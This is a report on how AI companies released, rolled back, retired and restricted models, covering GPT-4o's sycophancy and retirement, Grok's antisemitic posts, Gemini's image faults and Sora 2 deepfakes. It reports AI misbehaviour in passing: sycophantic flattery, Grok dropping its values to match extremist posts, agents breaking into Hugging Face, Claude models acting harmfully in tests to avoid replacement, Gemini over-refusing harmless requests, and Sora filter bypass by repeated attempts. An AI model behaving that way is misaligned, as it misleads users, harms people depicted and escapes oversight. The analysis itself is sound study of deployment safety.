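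The first experiment compared some flattery with none, while the second compared a lot with the usual amount. That usual amount was already considerable, since the ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Approval may therefore rise with flattery up to about the level of today's chatbots and then fall. If so, OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to reach that level but not to go far beyond it.

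Flattering advice also did less damage than most experts expected. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than those who had talked to none. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that such people would move apart. The chatbot slanted its arguments but also supplied facts and objections that people had overlooked. The benefit largely disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, though people who used it did not end up further apart than those who used none.

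This is reassuring about average people making economic decisions, but less so about the people OpenAI later worried about, whose conversations concerned suicide, spirits or secret mathematical discoveries. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. Even if the new version were terrible for all 70, the average rating would hardly change, and some would probably give it a thumbs up.

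### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its post-mortem OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves updates:

- It would treat behaviour, including personality, hallucination and deception, as a ground for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
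- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and make sycophancy evaluations part of the launch process.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The evidence is strongest for the new evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) included a sycophancy score for GPT-4o's successor. OpenAI had also measured sycophancy directly in early A/B tests of the new model, which fixed the worst weakness of the April trial, its reliance on whether people liked the model.

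OpenAI has also documented some updates much better. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of 15 August 2025 with an update of 3 October that more than 170 mental health experts had worked on. It reports that the update gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards for people in distress. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models again in August 2026, it published a full card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), on the same day. In early 2025, such an update might have got only a few lines in the release notes.

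But the safety sections of that card have no sycophancy score, and neither do those of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). OpenAI instead reports tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, in which another AI plays a difficult user over a long conversation. These tests measure the worst harms more directly than a flattery score does, but they might miss a chatbot that tells a healthy person to invest in a bad cafe.

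It is harder to establish whether behaviour problems now block launches. The August 2026 update did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test, but OpenAI released it anyway, saying that online experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad answers about self-harm. The company promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

This resembles April 2025, when one test also gave a warning and a trial on users gave reassurance. An important difference is that in 2026 OpenAI checked directly for harmful answers, rather than whether users liked the model. OpenAI's offline tests have also been poor at forecasting real rates of misbehaviour, so the decision may have been right. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, so a short trial could miss a real increase, and OpenAI did not say how large the trial was.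 There would be better evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise if it had held back an update because of such a result.

There is clearer evidence that OpenAI treated behaviour as a reason to block a release step for its coding agents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that GPT-6 Astra models had to pass before staff could use them, followed by a period of restricted use. The concern there was unauthorised actions by agents rather than how a chatbot talks to users.

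The promises about volunteers and testers are difficult to check. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so nobody could show that it had broken the promise. The safety sections of the two 2026 cards mention experiments on users but no volunteer phase and no verdict from hands-on testers. People outside the company therefore cannot tell whether testers now have more influence.

Commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. HH had also won on measures that included how often people came back.

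### Sycophancy measured since

On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less often among paying users. These results agree fairly well with the offline test, where the fast version's score was 64 per cent lower than GPT-4o's.

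However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If it judged the finished model by a similar score, the test was not fully independent, much as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had not been in April. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that a model trained this way learns to flatter without people noticing, but still calls subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term.

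In October 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at a Stanford laboratory compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and also found progress. Nina Vasan, the laboratory's director, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

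In 2026 Anthropic reported, in figures that Willison quotes, that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A low average can therefore hide high rates on subjects where people have few other ways to check the answer.

The broadest comparison is less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, each from a user leaning one way on a decision, to another 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. This imbalance had shown no significant upward or downward trend since 2024.

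This does not refute OpenAI's figures, because a model can stop praising absurd ideas and still give users more reasons for what they already want to do. But it suggests that the industry has dealt with the first, embarrassing kind of sycophancy more than with the second, ordinary kind. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested these models through APIs, so their results may not reflect what people see in an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same prompts to four companies' models through their consumer apps and their APIs and found that the results differed.

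### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, which Musk also owns. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. Four days later Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). X deleted some of the posts several hours later.

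xAI apologised on 12 July and gave an explanation. It had changed some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the change had unexpectedly added old instructions to those that Grok received. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

One of the old instructions described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to follow the tone and context of the user's post. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that this led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, "including any unsavory posts", when it should have refused. The instructions also steered Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to be more engaging. Grok was therefore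 also going along with its users, but in public and with extremists.

xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub. It stressed that the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok. Musk seemed less sure. On the day of the apology he wrote that he had spent hours trying to find a middle way between "woke" answers and Hitler-praising ones through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The two statements are compatible if the instructions triggered behaviour that the model had picked up in training. In that case, removing them would stop the posts without removing the tendency. Running the old instructions on a different company's model would help show how much of the blame belongs to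 each.

OpenAI overrode a warning that its staging had produced, while xAI did little staging and mentioned no trial on a small share of users in its explanation. Even a crude trial would probably have worked for xAI, because Grok's faults were obvious to anyone who read its posts, whereas many users liked GPT-4o's flattery. If xAI had applied the new instructions to only 1% of requests for the first 16 hours, Grok would have written about 1% as many such posts, which would still have been plenty for staff to notice.

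### The review steps promised in May

xAI had already had its warning. On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. It said that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. In February it had given a similar explanation when Grok briefly censored some sources, and had blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

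After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

These steps did not prevent the July posts less than eight weeks later. According to xAI, the instructions came in through a change to other code, so a reviewer who read only the prompt file could have missed them. Publishing a prompt helps only if the published text is everything the model receives. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can matter a great deal. Reviewers therefore need to see the assembled instructions and some sample answers the model gives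 under them.

The monitoring team should have been the second line of defence, but Grok praised Hitler in public for 16 hours before anyone switched it off. xAI may not have set up the team by July, or the team may have lacked the authority to act. A log of who first raised the alarm, and when, would show whether the warning was missed or ignored.

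## Withdrawing a model that people rely on: GPT-4o after GPT-5

OpenAI and xAI could undo their bad updates quickly because hardly anyone had got used to them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company also rolled back an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. GPT-4o was harder to withdraw. By August 2025 it had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's (2026) count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and some people had come to depend on it in their work or emotional lives. OpenAI removed it, restored it for paying users within days, and removed it again six months later.

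### One system in place of eight models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the company told customers that they would no longer need to choose the right model for a task. A program called a router would send each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI said the router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". The company kept training the router on signals such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models manually.

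The plan addressed a real problem. Sam Altman called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*), and few people had used it to choose a better model. Willison quotes figures from Altman showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent after the launch. Among subscribers to the paid Plus tier, it rose from 7 to 24 per cent.

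OpenAI added GPT-5 to ChatGPT and removed the old models in a single step. According to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI would remove eight models, including GPT-4o, and open old conversations in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. GPT-5 reached users gradually, but each account lost the old models as soon as it got the new one. Only companies and developers using the API kept them.

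The router broke on launch day. Altman wrote the next day, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that it had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had therefore seemed "way dumber". The bug itself was ordinary, but OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from the menu on launch day, so people could not go back to it while OpenAI repaired the router.

### The return of GPT-4o

Some users objected that GPT-5 was worse at their work, and others mourned GPT-4o. One Reddit user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes (quoted in Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*).

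Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days after the launch began. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work, with some overlap. Demands about users' rights appeared in 28 per cent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 15 per cent of the others. Lai suggests that being forced to switch turned private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the two measures are close in meaning, since complaining of having no choice is similar to claiming a right to choose. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

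Altman gave in the day after the launch and promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it in their menu, adding, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI would want to tell people when and how GPT-4o would go, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans", according to *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*.

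OpenAI also let GPT-5 users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported that the weekly limit for the reasoning mode rose to 3,000 messages, up from the 200 that The Decoder had reported, and that Altman said a warmer personality was coming. In November the company released a successor with a warmer default tone, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025).

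The reversal was quick because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for API customers. But it was only partial, since free users never got the model back and paying users did not always get it. In September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whatever model the user had selected. Wu counts this switching among the protest's main grievances, and it affected the conversations for which many people wanted GPT-4o.

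### The second retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give safety as a reason.

The percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, and 0.1 per cent of that is 800,000 people, though OpenAI did not say which user total the percentage was based on. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so its share among them was higher. If 5 per cent of users paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users.

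The #keep4o protest peaked around the retirement date. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort them by content. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two reasons. People who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical of GPT-4o's users, but the mix of reasons suggests that the protest was about more than companionship.

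This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision to withdraw GPT-4o. Whether it kept its August 2025 promise depends on which version of the promise is considered, and the dates in its own announcements allow a comparison.

| Model removed from ChatGPT | Announced | Removal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first time | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5 | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 days |
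| GPT-4o, second time | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

OpenAI told people when and how it would withdraw GPT-4o, so it met the minimum that Turley had described. But 15 days is hard to call "plenty of notice", and it was much less than API customers usually get. In 2026 OpenAI emailed them about a group of shutdowns three to six months ahead, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's forum. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Still, Altman had said from the start that the model's future depended on how many people used it, so nobody had reason to think it would stay permanently.

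OpenAI said GPT-4o would remain in the API, which might have given determined users a way to keep using it. But Wu points out that on 17 February the company removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before several changes to the personality people had come to know.

The longer notice for o3 and GPT-4.5 suggests that OpenAI has become more careful, though not consistently. After it removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026, a user who had built work routines around it wrote *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, asking for the model back. A company that replaces its models every few months can expect this objection repeatedly.

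### How many people rely on ChatGPT emotionally

Months before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI had published evidence that some users would take such a change badly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported a November 2024 survey of 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Both the heaviest users and a random sample appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heaviest users reported slightly more distress. But the respondents had volunteered, and the survey could not show how many users would be seriously upset.

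For the same study, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million voice conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence. They followed about 6,000 heavy users over three months. Most of these people rarely or never showed any given sign, but a small number showed one in more than half of their conversations. The classifiers can't determine whether the chatbot made anyone dependent, because lonely people may use the chatbot more.

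The second study was a controlled trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on emotional dependence, measured partly by questions about distress at being separated from the chatbot.

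Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this pattern doesn't prove that heavy use caused the dependence. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The participants were mostly light users, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and after a week their average dependence score was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share, with some overlap between the groups, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, each share is about 1.2 million people. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include only one or two who showed signs of such attachment, so the trial provides little evidence about the group most likely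 to suffer when a model is withdrawn.

OpenAI warned that signs this rare are hard to count. If its classifiers wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.15 per cent. The estimates also cover all of ChatGPT when most people were using GPT-5, so they do not show how many people were attached to GPT-4o.

None of this measures harm from withdrawal, because neither study took the model away from some people at random and followed them afterwards. The protest posts show that many people were upset, but not how long it lasted or whether anyone became ill. OpenAI could find out more by using its own records to compare signs of distress before and after 13 February among subscribers who used GPT-4o every day and similar subscribers who used another model. It could also compare the paying users, who had two weeks' notice, with the free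 users who lost the model overnight in August, though these groups differ in other ways.

### Respecting a choice or prolonging a harm

Two weeks after GPT-4o returned, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over other mental health crises. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market in May 2024 after too little safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

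Some people inside OpenAI also wanted the model gone. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Roon later deleted the post, which Wu quotes.

Some evidence suggests that the replacement was safer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. After the October update, clinicians compared the two models' answers in difficult conversations. They found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 where users showed emotional reliance, and 52 per cent fewer on self-harm and suicide. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI ran these comparisons itself, and the percentages do not describe everyday use because it chose conversations likely to go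 wrong.

Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o also had a reasonable case. They were paying for a particular product, most of them presumably came to no harm, and many had found no replacement that suited them. Willison, drawing on a video by Professor Casey Fiesler, noted that a chatbot should be more careful with life advice, but that losing the chatbot without warning could hurt someone who already relied on it. Withdrawing the model may have posed the greatest risk to the same users it was most likely to harm.

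*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes part of the users' case. It treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. If so, the models that most need to be withdrawn could have the most determined defenders, a problem for staged release that better engineering would not solve. But users also protest when companies remove harmless features they like, so a campaign to keep a model is not in itself evidence that the model manipulated anyone.

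Withdrawal also causes distress once, while any harm from continued use adds up over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the model causes a crisis for one user in 1,000, and that keeping it causes a crisis for one in 10,000 each month, compared with moving people to its successor. Keeping it for ten months then does as much harm as withdrawing it at once, and the developer will still have to withdraw it one day. A delay is worthwhile if it makes the eventual loss easier to bear, for instance by giving people time to try other models or talk to someone, but it makes things worse if they become more attached in the meantime.

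OpenAI's actions fit neither position well. If it thought GPT-4o was dangerous to vulnerable people, it is hard to see why users should have been able to keep it for another six months by paying. If it thought the model was safe enough, it could have given the remaining users more than 15 days' notice. Sending emotional conversations to safer models was the most defensible part of its approach, because it reduced the risk without taking GPT-4o away. OpenAI had also announced this plan on 2 September, more than three weeks before Turley's statement.

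### What other developers promise

Anthropic has made the broadest public commitment. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model about its development and preferences before retiring it. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models and the harmful actions that Claude models had taken in some tests to avoid being replaced. Anthropic also gives API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

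Preserving a model's weights does not give anyone access to it, but the company can still bring it back later. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it kept available to paying subscribers after retiring it in January 2026. It has not promised to do this for every model, since each one it keeps running adds to its costs. OpenAI's notices about GPT-4o contain no commitment to preserve the weights or offer the model again.

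Makers of companion apps, whose users expect a relationship from the start, have handled removals and shutdowns no better. Lai writes that when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt as if their companion had died. When the app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere, while others saw theirs as inseparable from the app and grieved. Lai recommends that developers plan for the end of a model by offering archives, optional continued access, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

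Users are fully protected against a model's withdrawal only if they have a copy of its weights. Two days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. People who have downloaded them can keep using them whatever OpenAI decides. For the same reason, OpenAI could not withdraw either model from those users if it turned out to harm people in the way the lawsuits describe.

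## Restrictions added after launch: Gemini, Sora 2 and Grok images

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model's users objected. Image and video generators can also harm people who have never used them, such as a woman whose photo a stranger has altered. Between 2024 and 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI each made such a tool widely available, through Gemini, Sora 2 and Grok respectively, and each restricted it after complaints. If a developer can undo part of a release, launching first and adding restrictions later might do little damage, depending on how soon the restrictions come and how much misuse they prevent.

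### Three ways to narrow a release

A developer can quickly pause a feature for everyone. This stops the feature from causing new harm, but it also ends the harmless uses, so there is pressure to bring it back. Limiting who may use the feature, for instance to paying customers, is nearly as quick, but the people who keep access can do everything they could do before. Blocking some outputs with filters or retraining keeps most of the feature available, but it takes longer to build, and filters miss some harmful outputs. None of these methods removes pictures that people have already copied.

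Suppose two companies each run a tool that produces 1,000 harmful images a day. The first pauses its tool after 10 days, when it has produced 10,000. After 3 days, the second adds a filter that stops 90 per cent of such images. The second company's total is 5,700 after 30 days and 12,700 after 100 days, passing the first company's total after about ten weeks.

### Gemini's false history

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to its chatbot Gemini, until then called Bard. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to avoid faults seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to suit users worldwide, he wrote, so someone who asked for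 football players or a person walking a dog should see people of more than one ethnicity.

This works when the request leaves open who is in the picture. Many requests do not, because they specify the person, as in Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog", or name a time and place. A request for the men who signed the American Declaration of Independence leaves nothing to vary. Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so Gemini varied the people anyway and produced historically inaccurate images.

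This looked worse because the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that this happened "over time", so it is unclear how much of the change came before the launch. Together, the two faults could make Gemini seem to avoid white people on purpose, and conservative politicians and newspapers drew that conclusion. Raghavan denied any such intention.

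Both faults came from Google's precautions. The company had prepared for the generator showing too few kinds of people, but apparently had not checked enough whether it would show variety where none belonged. A few hundred test requests about particular historical groups would probably have revealed the problem. Google seems to have agreed, since it promised "extensive testing" before turning the feature back on.

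The images went viral in the week of 19 February, and Google paused the generation of all images of people that Thursday (Fox Business, *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*). A spokesperson promised an improved version "soon" (Platformer, *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*). The following Monday, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within the "next couple of weeks, few weeks" (Reuters, *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*, 2024).

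Images of people took six months to return. In August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that they would come back with a newer image model, Imagen 3. An early version would go to paying users first, and only in English. Gemini would still refuse photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its evaluations and red teaming. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) noted that free users still could not make images of people in October. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that they got the feature later, after Google had added it to Gmail and Docs.

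Google staged the second release much more carefully than the first. It may have spent some of the six-month delay waiting for Imagen 3 rather than making repairs, but it did not say how much. Little harm remained after the pause. People had saved and shared the false images, but these embarrassed Google more than anyone shown in them.

### Invitations for Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes realistic video with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an iPhone app for sharing the videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) described a staged release, with initial access through "limited invitations", a ban on video uploads and restrictions on uploading photos of people. The app would not make videos of public figures from a text description. It would also block videos of other real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo. Users of cameo recorded their face and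 voice and decided who could use them. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) told users that the aim was to put them in control of their likeness "end-to-end".

The first stage grew quickly. Sora reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, an article from a University of North Carolina law journal. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) gives the time as a week and a half. Not everyone who downloaded the app had an invitation, so the download count doesn't show how many people were making videos.

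A more basic weakness of the invitations was that they limited who could make a video, but not who could watch it once somebody had posted it elsewhere. Clips soon flooded the older social networks, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. Releasing a model to one group of users at a time limits the damage from a fault when the harm stays within the group. But a fake video harms the person it depicts, who usually has no account, and the harm grows with the audience.

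Sora users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing from police. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reported that they also made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Another video showed the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, begged people to stop sending her videos of her father.

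The cartoon characters appeared because OpenAI had chosen an opt-out policy, which allowed them unless their owners objected. OpenAI probably never meant to block videos of dead public figures either. The system card's ban on public figures contains no exception for the dead, but OpenAI later defended "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. Videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, were a clear failure of the safeguards, because OpenAI's policy had required his consent from the start and he had not given it.

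OpenAI had therefore foreseen the misuse of people's likenesses and named it among the main risks. Its published tests measured the share of forbidden videos that the safeguards caught in six categories, including nudity, violence, self-harm and extremism. They did not measure how often the app would make an otherwise acceptable video of a famous person who had not consented, as happened to Cranston.

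The published rates also left room for users to succeed by trying repeatedly. For sexual content using somebody's likeness, the safeguards caught 98.4 per cent of the forbidden videos. If each attempt independently had a 1.6 per cent chance of success, a user who tried 50 times would have a 55 per cent chance of getting at least one video through. For violence and gore, where the safeguards caught 95.1 per cent, the chance would be 92 per cent. Ordinary users would succeed less often, because OpenAI tested with prompts written to defeat the safeguards, but a popular app has many users who try to do the same.

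### What OpenAI changed, and the end of the app

OpenAI made its first concession to studios and other rights holders on Friday 3 October, three days after the launch, when Sam Altman promised them more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". In *Sora update #1*, he warned that some unwanted videos would still get through and argued that having a product out let the company "do more than just theorize". This is the usual argument for learning from use, but it is weak here because Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed the matter at length before the launch, and any large studio or talent agency could have told the company in September how it would react.

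The dispute was mainly about who had to act. Under opt-out, a studio or an actor had to find the videos, complain and wait. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (NPR, *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, 2025). Under opt-in, material should appear without its owner's consent only when the filter makes a mistake.

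Dead public figures got less protection. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the app would block videos of King. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that other estates could ask for the same block, but it was up to them to do so. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* notes that other famous historical figures remained available. A family without a lawyer or a press office would have struggled to notice the videos.

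On 20 October, OpenAI then issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. In the statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Cranston thanked the company and was presumably satisfied with the changes. OpenAI also said it would keep well-known characters off the app's public feed and take down existing videos that broke the new rules, though it could not remove copies on other networks.

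OpenAI published no measurements from before and after these changes, so their effect is hard to judge. MacRumors reported that the new limits reduced interest in the app. A drop in interest is consistent with the filters working, but viral apps often fade anyway. Meanwhile, OpenAI widened access again by dropping the invitation requirement in several countries and, on 23 March 2026, beginning to let people make videos from photos of family and friends. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users had to attest that everyone in the photo had consented. The company applied stricter filters to these videos than to others, but it now relied on the user's word in place of a restriction.

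The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026) explained that the app used a lot of computing power that other teams wanted, and that the company was turning to coding tools and business customers. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let it use more than 200 characters. It reportedly learned of the decision half an hour after the two companies met about a Sora project. The app shut down on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* listed 24 September as the API's shutdown date.

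There is little sign that the closure was a safety measure. OpenAI had relaxed a safeguard the day before, and no reporting suggests that deepfakes led to the decision. The closure ended any chance of finding out whether the autumn restrictions would have held. It also gave nothing to the people in the videos. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) quotes critics who complained that those people had no means of redress for harm that outlasts the app.

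### Counting Grok's images

In December 2025, about five months after Grok praised Hitler on X, xAI gave all its users tools for making and editing images. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) described how people could have Grok alter online photos of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Results posted on X were public, and the person in the photo could often see them.

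xAI had promised little restraint beforehand. It had marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected. Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean somebody was underage, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, summarises. The flood that followed is therefore hard to call a departure from xAI's plan. The company's promises date from January, when it began to restrict the tool.

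Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported an early estimate by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. The New York Times made a larger count, and a record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reproduces its method. On 22 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published the highest figure.

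| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
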